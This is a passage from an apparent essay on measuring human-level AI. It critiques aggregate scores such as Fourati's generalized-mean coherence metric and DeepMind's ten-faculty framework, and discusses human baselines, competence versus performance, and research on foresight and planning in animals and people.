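| 10% | 91% | 79% | 53% | 10% |
| 50% | 95% | 93% | 91% | 50% |

With an average, any ability can make up for any other point for point, so ten extra points of hearing offset ten lost points of memory. Under the geometric mean, compensation is proportional, so doubling one score cancels out halving another, but nothing can make up for a zero. Strong abilities compensate even less for weak ones under the harmonic mean, and not at all under the lowest-score rule. Oddly, raising one ability from 0% to 1% adds 63 points to the geometric mean, while raising it from 10% to 50% adds only 14. A memory at 1% is hardly more useful than no memory, yet the overall score depends heavily on whether an examiner records a very poor performance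 as zero.

Which assumption is right depends on the work. A system with perfect scores on nine abilities and a zero on the tenth would complete 90% of tasks, as its average score implies, if each task used only one ability and the tasks were divided equally among the ten. It would complete none if every task needed all ten abilities. Real tasks fall somewhere in between, and nobody has measured where.

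Fourati prefers to cover a range of assumptions with a single formula, the generalized mean:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest score. Fourati calculates Mₚ for values of p from −1 to 1 and takes the average height of the resulting curve, calling this a measure of coherence. GPT-5 falls from 58% to 24%, and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%. (The 58% is one point higher than the published total.)

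The formula can't handle a zero when p is negative, because it would have to divide by zero. Fourati therefore replaces each zero with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16% instead of the exact value of 0%. A replacement a thousand times smaller would have halved the 16%. The overall figure of 24% changes less, and would be about 22% with a true zero.

Most of the fall comes from memory storage. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that gets 30% for storage and is otherwise identical. Its average is only three points higher, at 61%, but its score by the coherence formula more than doubles, to about 55%. Whether that is a merit or a defect of the formula depends on whether a poor memory holds back everything else. Fourati argues that it does, because people need working memory to reason and durable long-term memory to learn, and because the weakest part of an engineered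 system often limits the whole. Khoja and Hiscott similarly write that a system is "arguably only as strong as its weakest link", which fits awkwardly with a score made by addition. But GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and nothing for memory storage, so its missing memory didn't hold back its mathematics score.

As further support, Fourati points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a later set of Chollet's grid puzzles, on which the strongest version scored about 18%. This is weak evidence, since there is no particular reason for percentages on unrelated scales to agree. A later result weakens it further. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that in December 2026 the winning entry in a contest to solve these puzzles scored 91.25%. A program can be very good at visual puzzles without being able to hear or to remember what happened last week, so a high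 score on them can't confirm that its abilities are balanced.

It is also unclear how far down the strict averaging should go, because each of the ten scores is itself a sum of narrower ones. When Fourati applies it to the narrower scores, GPT-5's 70% for on-the-spot reasoning drops to 5%, mainly because the model scored zero on adaptation, a card-sorting test in which the rule changes without warning. Its 60% for hearing drops to nearly zero. Fourati concludes that even 24% is generous. But at this level of detail, plenty of competent adults would fail too. Someone who is tone-deaf might score zero for musical judgement, and a strict geometric mean would then give them zero for hearing and therefore zero for intelligence overall.

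### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues published a framework in March 2026 that also has ten items, but a different set. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that rely on several of the eight. The list draws on brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models as well as on psychological testing.

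Planning is more prominent here than in the CHC-based score. It is one of the executive functions, the abilities that direct behaviour towards a goal, along with setting a goal and keeping to it. Breaking a problem into subgoals is one of five steps in problem solving. Memory includes prospective memory, which is remembering to do something planned at the right time, such as buying milk on reaching the shop. Prospective memory matters because a plan is of little use if the person or machine forgets to carry it out.

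Burnell and colleagues split continual learning between two faculties: learning, which is acquiring knowledge, and memory, which is keeping it. They say that a robust system should do both as part of a continuous process. An editing system that never takes in the boss's correction has failed at learning, while one that takes it in but has lost it a month later has failed at memory. Burnell and colleagues admit that the two faculties may be hard to separate in practice.

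The protocol has three stages. First, examiners give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should vary in difficulty and format, outsiders should check them, and the answers should stay private so that developers can't train on them. Second, a large and representative sample of adults does the same tasks under the same conditions. Third, the examiners work out what percentage of the sample the system beats on each faculty. The resulting profile has ten percentiles and no total score, so the examiners don't have to choose how to average them.

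When interpreting a profile, Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the human median in even one of the ten faculties "shows significant cognitive weaknesses". By that standard, most people have significant cognitive weaknesses, because most are below the median in something. If the ten scores were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. Human abilities are correlated, but even if every pair of scores had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed a bell curve, the figure would be only one in eleven. A score below the median is a sensible warning about where a system may struggle, but requiring a system to have no such scores is a very demanding test of human-level intelligence.

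DeepMind's public definition of AGI is stricter still. Legg helps direct the DeepMind Institute, a forum for essays about AGI that the company launched in September 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, its opening essay reserves the term AGI for a system that can do every kind of thinking the human brain can do. The essay acknowledges that current systems still fail at some basic tasks and predicts that those gaps will close soon. Legg told the *Financial Times* that it was too early to declare AGI achieved. One clear failure is enough to justify that answer when the definition requires every capability. Showing that a system meets the definition is much harder, because it requires checking all of them.

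The tests needed for such a check didn't exist in March 2026. Burnell and colleagues found good benchmarks for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good benchmarks were also fully public. To fill the gaps, they announced a competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. It had $200,000 in prizes and five tracks, one for each of those four faculties and one for executive functions. Entries closed on 16 April, and Google planned to announce the results on 1 June.

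According to *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), an entrant's account, the competition asked for new tests because general benchmarks mix recall with reasoning. Entrants could try their tests on a range of leading models, but a large, representative sample of people would still have to take a prize-winning test before it could contribute to a cognitive profile. Learning, planning and goal-setting were in the areas where DeepMind thought the gaps in testing were largest. Its framework therefore classifies these abilities more clearly than it measures how well machines perform them.

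### Whether human factors fit machines

Factor analysis describes how people differ. It can't detect an ability that everyone has to the same degree, because scores that never vary don't correlate with anything. If all adults were equally good at remembering in the evening what they had done that morning, no factor for it would appear, even though people need that ability to look after themselves. A list of human factors might therefore leave out abilities that people can take for granted and machines can't. It might also divide abilities in ways that don't apply to machines, because people differ in their genes, schooling and health, while language models differ in other ways. *A Definition of AGI* cites research in which many AI capabilities correlated strongly with the amount of computing used in training. Factor analysis of a set of models might well produce a factor that looked like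 general intelligence but mostly reflected the scale of their training.

GPT-5's scores support the objection, since they show full marks for mathematics and no lasting memory. This combination was normal in language models of 2025 but is extremely rare in people, where it usually results from brain damage. Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated this, noting that on-the-spot reasoning predicts how well people do on other mental tests but may not do so for AI systems, so they give every broad ability the same weight.

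Equal weights are reasonable when we don't know which abilities matter most, but they don't help if the abilities are the wrong ones. Working memory, storage and retrieval, three of the ten, are all kinds of memory. Merging them into one ability would give GPT-5 a memory score of about 27%, the average of 40%, 0% and 40%. With no change in the model, its total across the eight resulting abilities would be 65% instead of 57%, and its geometric mean would rise from 0% to 58%. Such regrouping is plausible, because DeepMind's framework puts long-term storage and retrieval under a single faculty and working memory under executive functions. That framework also leaves speed out of its own ten faculties because speed depends partly on hardware, while the CHC-based score gives it ten points. Both groups started from research on people but divided abilities differently, and the choice of division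 matters more when the rule for combining scores penalizes low scores more heavily.

Burnell and colleagues present their taxonomy only as a starting point and expect to revise it. They think it likely that some aspects of human cognition are irrelevant to machines and that machines will have abilities people lack. The taxonomy also avoids one version of the objection, because they say it concerns what a system can accomplish and not how. A machine therefore doesn't need an inner part corresponding to each faculty.

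Another difficulty is that a test contains only a sample of tasks. An examiner who gives a person twenty puzzles and reports a score for reasoning assumes that the person would do about as well on similar puzzles. This assumption has already failed for machines. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when each puzzle was described in words instead of shown as a picture. An engineer also found that models did much worse on ARC puzzles after he enlarged them, although the logic was unchanged and people would barely notice the difference. In both cases the reasoning score partly measured perception. Burnell and colleagues ask for several formats within each faculty partly for this reason, and they also want developers to test a system on the actual work it will do. They acknowledge that researchers still have to show how scores on the ten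 faculties relate to performance in real tasks.

The objection therefore weakens high scores more than low ones. In one of the storage tests in *A Definition of AGI*, the test-taker is introduced to a few fictional characters and, after 48 hours' worth of other experiences, has to say which of them was the botanist. A system that can't answer has failed to retain something most adults could, whichever theory of memory is correct. A person who answers correctly can probably also remember a client's name and what the client disliked about the last draft, since these abilities tend to go together in people, but a machine would have to be tested on those as well.

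## Which humans set the standard, and under what conditions

An examiner who claims that most adults could remember which character was the botanist has to decide which adults to test and whether they may write the name down. "Human-level" isn't a definite standard until someone chooses the people, the tools they and the machine may use, and how to count what each learned before the test, and any of these choices can change whether the machine passes.

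### Which people

Suppose ten people try an unfamiliar puzzle. Four solve it, in 20, 30, 50 and 90 moves, and the other six give up. A system solves it in 40 moves.

| Human standard | Moves | The system's result |
|---|---|---|
| Best solver | 20 | Needs twice as many |
| Second-best solver | 30 | Needs a third more |
| Median solver | 40 | Equal |
| Whole group | Most never finish | Beats eight people out of ten |

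The system is below human level, exactly at it or well above it, depending on the row. Counting only the people who finish gives a stricter standard than counting everyone, because it ignores the six who failed. That standard can also become easier to beat when people do better. Suppose three of the six quit out of boredom, and would each have finished in 60 moves for better pay. With that pay, the median solver would need 60 moves instead of 40. Measured against the whole group, the system would still beat eight people out of ten. ARC-AGI-3 involves the same choice, because it scores a system by comparing its moves with people's.

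The human standard may depend on how much participants are paid. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of how people do on Chollet's grid puzzles, warns that its averages describe typical Amazon Mechanical Turk workers at one rate of pay. Whether any human can solve a puzzle may be a more durable measure, but it is a very hard standard for a system to meet across many puzzles, because a different person may solve each one.

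An expert standard has the same problem when it covers several fields. A system that has to match a chemist at chemistry and a tax lawyer at tax is held to a standard that no one person meets. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses Buckner's term "anthropofabulation" for scoring nonhumans against an inflated idea of human competence. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) report in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that real experts average only about 70% on one set of PhD-level science questions.

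Burnell and colleagues propose setting the standard with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to an American high-school diploma. They want the sample to cover a wide range of people and to include knowledge and abilities that develop fully only in adulthood, usually with the help of schooling. For their most demanding profile, they use the 99th percentile rather than the top score because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate. For example, one lucky player could have set the 20-move record. The schooling requirement makes sense for tasks like reading a contract, but it is harder to justify for remembering a face or planning a day, and it excludes many of the world's adults.

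Romero and colleagues would include everybody. They give each problem a difficulty level

L = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of the world's population that would solve it. If the base B is 10, a problem that one person in a hundred can solve is at level 2, and one that only one in a thousand can solve is at level 3. Nobody has tested the world's population, so Romero and colleagues asked language models to estimate p from the results of narrower groups, such as the 15-year-olds who take the PISA school tests. They checked the method by having the models predict a whole sample's results from those of a subgroup. On a set of reasoning puzzles the predictions were off by only three or four percentage points on average. On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, they were off by 12 to 16 points, and their correlation with the true results was 0.5 to 0.7. The subgroup's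 own results, with no adjustment, had a correlation of about 0.83. The whole world is an attractive standard in principle, but these estimates are not yet good enough to replace testing people.

### Which tools, and how long to look

Burnell and colleagues favour testing a whole system, with its notes, search and code, because the parts are hard to separate and a score for the model alone would not show how the system performs in use. They also point out that the human brain has specialised parts. The drawback, as with the person and the calculator, is that the model gets credit for what its tools do. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system is allowed to look up the date of a battle, a test of its historical memory becomes a test of searching. Burnell and colleagues therefore say that people in the comparison should at least have the same tools.

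That rule prevents an unfair contest between a system with a search engine and a person without one, but the same rule can still affect the two differently. If the examiner bans notes, the new video editor still remembers yesterday's corrections, while a model with fixed weights starts the next session without them. If the examiner allows notes, the test measures how well each can do the job with ordinary aids. Both tests are legitimate, but a score of zero without notes is weak evidence of how a model would do with them, and an employer would usually care more about the result with notes.

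Viewing conditions matter too, even when the people and the questions stay the same. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, gave 960 questions about images to people and to 20 AI models. In one condition, people saw each image for 80 milliseconds, too briefly to move their eyes around it, and then read the question. They chose the correct answer from two options 66.9% of the time, and 13 models did better. When people read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked, they got 81.0% right, and only six models did better.

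Even that is below the best people can do. On one benchmark with small details in large images, the published human score was 98.95%, but people in Kang and colleagues' experiment got at most 60.6%, probably in part because they couldn't zoom in. The published score also covers more questions, in a different format. The researchers ran the experiment because published baselines were so poorly documented. Of the 101 reports they had reviewed that introduced benchmarks of this kind, 52 had no human baseline, and only one gave a time limit for the people tested. Reporting standards could help. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reports on AI in chemistry and biology, evaluators should state how many people they tested, any likely bias in recruitment, and how the human test differed from the AI's.

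### Performance and competence

A low score may reflect the test more than the ability. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from linguistics: competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when asked to use that knowledge. Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. When psychologists show them objects that float without support, they stare for longer, apparently in surprise. The distinction can also help show that a difference in competence is real. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers raised one, Nim, in a human family and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it more likely that he lacked the competence.

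Firestone suggests three ways to compare people and machines more fairly. The first is to give machines human limits. Some tiny changes to a picture fool an image classifier but are invisible to people, which seems to show that the two see very differently. When researchers filtered the classifier's input through a model of the human retina, the changes that still made it label a cat as a dog also looked doglike to people. The second is to give people a machine's limits. Classifiers confidently labelled meaningless patterns as crosswords or bagels, and people who had to choose from the same labels picked the classifier's answer more often than chance. The third is to give each the version of a task that suits it, as psychologists do when they reward children with stickers and adults with money.

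Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, apply the distinction to language models. In one experiment, people beat models at matching verbs to subjects in deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompts, the models did as well as the people or better. Millière and Rathkopf also compare a model that must answer immediately to a student doing sums in her head, and a model that may write out its reasoning to a student with pen and paper.

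It is often unclear which obstacles are incidental. Models that were good at analogies between strings of letters got worse when experimenters shuffled the alphabet. Critics concluded that the models couldn't really reason by analogy. Defenders replied that the shuffled version also required counting positions, which the models did badly without a tool. A defender could explain away almost any failure like this, so examiners need to test the explanation by removing the suspected obstacle, leaving the rest of the task unchanged and seeing whether the failure goes away. The failure went away for the babies but not for Nim. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the errors of attributing human abilities to a model too easily and of dismissing an ability because it doesn't look human. Someone who uses the system for work may not care which error the examiner made, since a failure caused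 by an incidental obstacle still leaves the work undone.

### Experience before the test

A definition based on performance ignores how much a system learned before the test, while Chollet's divides by it, so the difference in how many words people and machines learn from is very important under his. Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, estimate that a child receives 10 million to 100 million words in early development, while developers often train large models on one trillion to ten trillion, which is ten thousand to a million times as many. The comparison is only rough because, as *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) points out, children also see, touch and talk to people, while the model in that study had only written text.

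The gap is not simply a matter of quantity. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, modelled the odds that a child says a given word as proportional to

(age)^κ

If κ is 1, doubling a child's age doubles the odds of knowing a word, and every month of listening counts the same. Frank fitted the model to parents' reports on 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months and found values of κ between 10.6 and 13.3. At 10.6, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 1,550. Small language models trained on 24 million words of speech to children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard, had a κ of about 1. Unlike these models, children get better at learning words as they go. But the experiment measured learning through changes to the weights of small models, so it doesn't show how well a large model can pick up a new word from its context window.

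People may owe some of their efficiency to evolution. Zador (2019) argues in *A critique of pure learning* that most animal behaviour is innate. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the burrows of their own. The genome is too small to list every connection in the brain, so it must contain compressed rules for wiring it. If evolution counts as learning, a newborn already has hundreds of millions of years of it, and comparing a child's first three years with a model's entire training is biased against the model.

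Patel replies, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, that evolution has to fit everything into about 3 gigabytes of DNA, so it gives people a way to learn rather than the knowledge itself. This goes too far if it means that a small genome can't provide any ready-made abilities. Spiders spin webs without lessons, and *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) offers an account of how a fairly simple genome can produce such abilities in circuits with trillions of connections.

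The size of the genome limits how much evolution can pass on. At six bytes a word, a 3-gigabyte genome would hold about 500 million words. People encounter roughly another 350 million words by college age, according to *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026). The total, 850 million, is still less than a thousandth of a trillion. This rough sum leaves out everything people see and touch, and the enormous number of lives it took to produce the genome.

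Evolution and training also supply different content. Karpathy, quoted by Willison, says that developers train models to imitate people and what they have put on the internet, rather than evolving them. Pope points out in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies. A model's training text, however, preserves what millions of people found out. Evolution probably explains part of why children need so little language, but children don't inherit knowledge of subjects such as chemistry.

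### Whether "human-level" is only a sociological comparison

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) doubts that "human-level" can define AGI. People differ in ability, culture, education and access to tools, and nobody has settled which tasks or resources to use. Majumdar argues that even a fixed baseline wouldn't help, because people are not general in any formal sense and routinely fail at arithmetic with large numbers that is trivial for a machine. The phrase therefore expresses a "sociological comparison" rather than a property of the system itself.

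Majumdar instead defines AGI relative to a set of tasks, the probability of meeting each one, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. The definition has to be relative, the argument goes, because a system that does one task well and another badly would pass if it were certain to meet the first and fail if it were certain to meet the second, even though the system itself is the same.

Majumdar also says that an arbitrarily small change in the probabilities can reverse the verdict, but the proof doesn't support this. It is true only of a system exactly at the threshold. A system that has to succeed 95% of the time and actually succeeds 99% of the time would still pass unless more than about 4% of the probability moved to tasks it always fails.

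The best reply is that other measurements also began with a choice of reference. Romero and colleagues point out that people can agree on the average human foot as a unit, then use it to measure individual feet and anything else. They also mention horsepower. Horses differ in strength, but once James Watt fixed a value, engineers could use the unit for a mill or a light bulb. A comparison with a stated group of people, on stated tasks and with stated tools, is equally definite, and Majumdar's framework allows it. But horsepower measures a single quantity. Comparing a system with a reference population can show where it stands in foresight and in memory, but not how much of one makes up for a lack of the other.

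## Foresight

Someone shows foresight when they represent a situation that hasn't happened yet and the representation affects what they do now. For example, a woman might picture her sister getting off a late train hungry and save some soup for her. Tests of animals, people and machines often measure only the representation or only its effect on behavior, so the same animal or program can seem far-sighted in one experiment and not in another.

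### Prediction, preparation and search

Foresight means making a forecast and using it to decide what to do, while prediction requires only the forecast. A forecaster can put the chance of rain at 90% and still go out without an umbrella. *Thinking Ahead* (Gong, Fan and colleagues, 2025) defines the terms somewhat differently. It uses "prediction" for simple forecasts, such as the next word in a text or a car's position a moment from now, and "foresight" for working out longer futures that involve several agents and what-if questions. This distinction is mostly about difficulty, and even a difficult forecast may not affect what anyone does.

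Some animals prepare for the future without representing it. Suddendorf and Corballis's *The evolution of foresight* gives the example of a hibernating animal that stores food for the winter though it has never lived through one. Gray squirrels bite the seeds out of white oak acorns before storing them, which stops the acorns from germinating, but leave red oak acorns alone. Natural selection can produce such a habit without any squirrel picturing a sprouting acorn. One way to tell such a habit from foresight is to change the circumstances. In one experiment, rats learned to avoid parts of a maze where food repeatedly spoiled or disappeared when they went to retrieve food, but they kept storing food there.

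Search can produce foresight. A chess program generates the positions that could follow from the current one, scores them and works back to the best move. This counts as foresight because future positions guide the present move, but it works only inside a game whose rules specify every possible next move. The woman with the soup had no list of legal moves, so she had to think of the hungry sister on her own. She also didn't need to search, because imagining one scene was enough.

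### Mental time travel

Suddendorf and Corballis coined the term "mental time travel" for the human ability to relive past events and "pre-live" future ones. They distinguish it from two simpler ways in which memory helps an animal prepare for the future. The simplest is a learned response to a present cue, as when an animal salivates at a sound that usually comes before food. The second uses general knowledge, as when somebody who knows that the sun sets in the evening brings a torch. Mental time travel uses episodic memory, the memory of particular events one has lived through, and recombines details from those events to imagine a new one. A person preparing for a job interview can remember earlier interviews, imagine what the panel might ask and try out replies.

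They argue that remembering evolved because it helps with the future, since natural selection can favor an accurate record of the past only if the record changes what happens to the animal next. This would explain why episodic memory is so unreliable. People readily form false memories in the laboratory, which would be a serious fault if memory were for keeping records but matters much less if it supplies material for imagining things. The argument is speculative, though other evidence fits it. Children become able to say accurately what they did yesterday and what they will do tomorrow at about the same age, around four.

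An animal can't describe what it imagines, so Suddendorf and Corballis propose testing its behaviour. The animal must voluntarily do something that solves a problem it will face only later, and the experimenter must rule out chance, instinct and simpler kinds of learning. The best evidence would come from unfamiliar situations and more than one kind of task. In 2007 they found no case in any other species that convincingly met this standard, though they didn't conclude that none existed. Corballis later changed his mind, and in *Language, Memory, and Mental Time Travel* he argues that the ability may go far back in evolution, citing work on great apes, rats, ravens, scrub jays and cuttlefish.

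### Planning for a need one doesn't feel yet

A person who isn't hungry can shop for tomorrow's breakfast. According to the 1985 Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, other animals can't do anything comparable, because they can't conceive of a need they don't have now. The hypothesis applies only to behaviour that an animal works out for itself, so instinctive food storage doesn't refute it.

A 2006 experiment came fairly close to showing that apes can plan for a need they don't currently have. Mulcahy and Call trained bonobos and orangutans to use a tool to get grapes out of an apparatus. They then blocked the apparatus, offered each ape two suitable tools and six unsuitable ones, and sent it to a waiting room for an hour. On average, the apes took a suitable tool and brought it back in 7 of 16 trials, and one orangutan did so in 15. An ape picking one object at random would take a suitable tool in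 4. Suddendorf and Corballis object that the same tools worked in every trial, so the apes may simply have learned to value them. Mulcahy and Call had run a control for this, but on four new animals, two of which never brought the tool back and so never learned that doing so earned a grape. The apes also presumably wanted grapes all along, so they could have fetched the tool without imagining a different need.

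Western scrub-jays provide a better test, because researchers can control when and where the birds are hungry. In a Cambridge experiment published in 2007, each jay spent six mornings split between two compartments. In one it got breakfast, and in the other it got nothing for the first two hours. Food was freely available for the rest of the day. The researchers ground up the food so that the birds couldn't store any, then gave eight jays whole pine nuts one evening, as Science News Explores' *A meal plan for birds* describes. The jays put most of the nuts in the compartment with no breakfast. In a second experiment, each compartment offered a different breakfast, and the jays preferred to store in each one the food it usually lacked.

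The jays had only one chance to store food, so they couldn't have learned from the results of storing it before. But they may just have a habit of spreading each kind of food around, which would protect them against a thief who raids one place. To separate this explanation from planning, Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021), in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays’ caching for the future*, tested nine Eurasian jays on a nine-day schedule in which the compartments rotated in the order A, B, C while the food alternated between peanuts and macadamia nuts. A bird that started with peanuts in A found peanuts there again on day 7, but macadamias on day 4. If the pattern continued, A would have macadamias again on day 10. A bird that plans should therefore store peanuts in A, while a bird that spreads each food around should store macadamias, which it had found there less often. The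 two explanations also predict opposite choices for B and C.

The jays did neither and spread their food about evenly over the three compartments. Eight of them did so again in a second experiment that compared food with no food. This means the case for planning in jays rests on fewer and less repeatable findings than one would like. It doesn't undo the earlier result, though, because the later work involved a different species and required the birds to track two overlapping cycles, which many people might fail to notice.

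### Ravens with tools and tokens

Ravens store food in the wild but don't habitually use tools, and nobody has seen them barter. Kabadayi and Osvath, in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, therefore used tool use and bartering to test whether planning in birds extends beyond storing food. They taught five captive ravens to open a box with a stone or to swap a token with a person for food, with four birds in each task. Later, in a different place, each raven had to choose from a tray holding the useful object and three useless ones. The box or the trading partner came back only after a delay.

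| Experiment | Tool task | Bartering task |
|---|---|---|
| Chose and used the object after 15 minutes | 79% | 78% of chosen tokens |
| Chose and used the object after 17 hours | 89% | 96% |
| Chose the object over an immediate treat, with a 15-minute wait | 74% | 73% |
| Chose the object over an immediate treat, with no long wait | 100% | 100% |

The 79% would have been higher if one female hadn't worked out how to open the box without the stone. The ravens always took the treat when the tray held no useful object, so choosing the stone or token meant giving up food they wanted. Kabadayi and Osvath emphasize the first trials, in which habit should matter least. The birds chose the right object in all eight first trials across the two tasks, and later used it in six.

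The results are impressive, but Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, shows that they may not require any picture of the future. His simulated animal keeps two kinds of memory: v, the value of doing something in response to a stimulus, and w, the value the stimulus has acquired by leading to good things. After it responds to stimulus S with behaviour B and meets a new stimulus S′, it updates both:

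Δv = α(u′ + w′ − v) and Δw = α(u′ + w′ − w)

Here u′ is the inborn value of the new stimulus, w′ is its acquired value, and α is the speed of learning. Suppose food is worth 1, α is 0.5 and everything else starts at zero. On the first trial the animal takes a stone, meets the box, uses the stone and gets food. The box's acquired value rises to 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. On the second trial, taking the stone leads to a box worth 0.5, so the value of taking the stone rises to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The animal has begun to favour the stone although it has never received food immediately after taking it. After more trials it will take the stone whenever it sees one.

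Lind's simulations reproduced the main patterns in both the raven and the ape studies. The ravens' training weakens the argument from first trials. They had already swapped the token 35 times before their first bartering test, so it could have acquired a high value by then. Kabadayi and Osvath take the perfect scores in the last experiment as a sign that ravens consider how far off a reward is, but these scores are weaker evidence than they seem because, according to Lind, the birds had had the most practice by then. Lind claims only that nobody can rule out this kind of learning in ravens, not that he has shown it.

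The ravens also wanted the food throughout, as far as anyone knows, so their performance is little evidence for or against the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis. *Route-planning and the comparative study of future-thinking* seems right to argue that the hypothesis is too narrow a test, because thinking about the future draws on several abilities, and no two species are likely to have all of them to the same degree. In *A spoon full of studies helps the comparison go down*, Scarf, Smith and Stuart (2014) held great apes and preschool children to the same criteria and reached a similarly graded conclusion, that some apes appear to have mental time travel and others don't. For both animals and machines, it is more useful to ask which future problems they can prepare for, and how different those problems can be from their training, than to ask whether they have foresight at all.

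### Memory and imagination in people

Some people with amnesia lose much of their ability to imagine the future along with their memory of the past. In 2007 Demis Hassabis and three colleagues studied five patients with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed to form new memories of events. They asked the patients to imagine and describe scenes such as lying on a beach in a tropical bay. Most of the patients gave much poorer descriptions than healthy people did, and their scenes were fragments that didn't fit together into one place. One patient did about as well as the healthy group. The result suggests that remembering a scene and inventing one use some of the same mechanisms, as Suddendorf and Corballis had proposed on other grounds.

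The case of K.C. complicates this. He knew facts, such as the difference between stalagmites and stalactites, and could play chess, but he couldn't recall a single event from his own life. Suddendorf and Corballis note that amnesic patients who can't answer simple questions about yesterday have also been unable to say what might happen tomorrow. Yet in 2012 Donna Kwan and colleagues reported that when K.C. chose between a smaller sum of money now and a larger sum later, he valued the later sum less the longer he would have to wait for it, at a rate within the normal range.

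K.C. could apparently take the future into account without picturing himself in it. General knowledge may have been enough, since anyone who knows what money is for knows that it will still be useful next year. If so, imagining a vivid scene is only one way to represent the future, and a machine that can't do it may still have some foresight. The choices were an undemanding test, however, because the experimenters supplied both options and stated the delay, so K.C. didn't have to think of anything that might happen. Episodic memory probably matters most when people have to come up with the possibilities themselves, as when someone planning a dinner party has to imagine that two of the guests may have fallen out.

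### How far ahead people plan

Board games let researchers measure foresight, or at least the part of it that consists of looking ahead through known moves. In *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues define planning as mentally simulating the consequences of possible actions and choosing the action with the highest expected value. This is difficult because N successive decisions with K options each can go in K^N ways. On an empty board of 36 squares, the first five moves can go in 36 × 35 × 34 × 33 × 32 ways, or about 45 million. Nobody considers them all, so researchers want to know which ones people do consider.

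van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, used such a board, four squares by nine, on which two players take turns and the first to get four pieces in a row wins. Their model of a player starts with a quick scoring rule that counts useful patterns, such as three pieces in a line with a gap. It then builds a tree of possible continuations, always extending the line of play that currently looks best. In their example, black has two candidate moves, which the rule scores at 2.3 and 1.8. The model follows up the 2.3 by considering three replies for white, which lead to positions worth 0.3, 4.8 and 5.2 to black. White will choose the one that is worst for black, so the move that looked like 2.3 is really worth 0.3, and the model turns to the other candidate. It drops unpromising branches altogether. It also overlooks some patterns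 at random, as a tired person does.

The model was fitted separately to each of 40 players and predicted about 41% of the moves not used in the fitting, far more than chance on a board with so many free squares. It also predicted, more loosely, how long players took over a move and where they looked. Observers who knew the game could hardly tell the model's play from a person's, and were right only 55% of the time.

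Planning depth in this model is the length of the best line of play it has found. For most people it was four to six moves, counting both players' moves. When 30 people played five sessions, their depth grew by about a quarter of a move per session, or one move altogether. They gained 90 points on the Elo rating scale used in chess, enough to score about 63% against their earlier selves. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. Depth also increased among 1,000 people who each played at least 100 games on their phones, so the effect isn't limited to the laboratory.

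Four to six moves is probably too high an estimate of how far ahead people consciously think, and players report looking less far ahead. The model often keeps searching after its decision has stopped changing, which people tend not to do, and adding a rule for stopping early lowers the estimate. The later moves in a line are also vaguer than the first few. The finding that depth increases with practice is more reliable than the estimate itself, because it holds under different assumptions. When people had 20 seconds a move instead of 5, they planned deeper but played no better, possibly because they overlooked more.

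Beginners don't look as far ahead. For *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) invented variations on noughts and crosses, some with unusual boards and some in which completing a line loses. They had 302 people play a selection of the games, each game once. A model that looks one move ahead, and scores a move only by how much it helps its own line or blocks the opponent's, fitted the players better than a model that searched about five moves deep. The one-move model was the best of three explanations in 37 of the 41 games. It did less well in games where completing a line loses and in ordinary noughts and crosses, which everyone had played before. Deeper models also caught up towards the end of a game, when fewer squares remain and looking ahead is easier.

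The two studies agree more than they appear to from their numbers. People plan only a little way ahead in a game they don't know, then plan deeper as they learn which patterns matter. They also adjust how far ahead they plan to suit the problem. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* reports that on puzzles needing one to eight steps of planning, people's first attempts best matched a planner that looked exactly as far ahead as the puzzle required. *Distinct developmental trajectories in the cognitive components of complex planning* tested people aged 8 to 25 on four-in-a-row and found that planning depth increased mainly from the middle to the end of adolescence.

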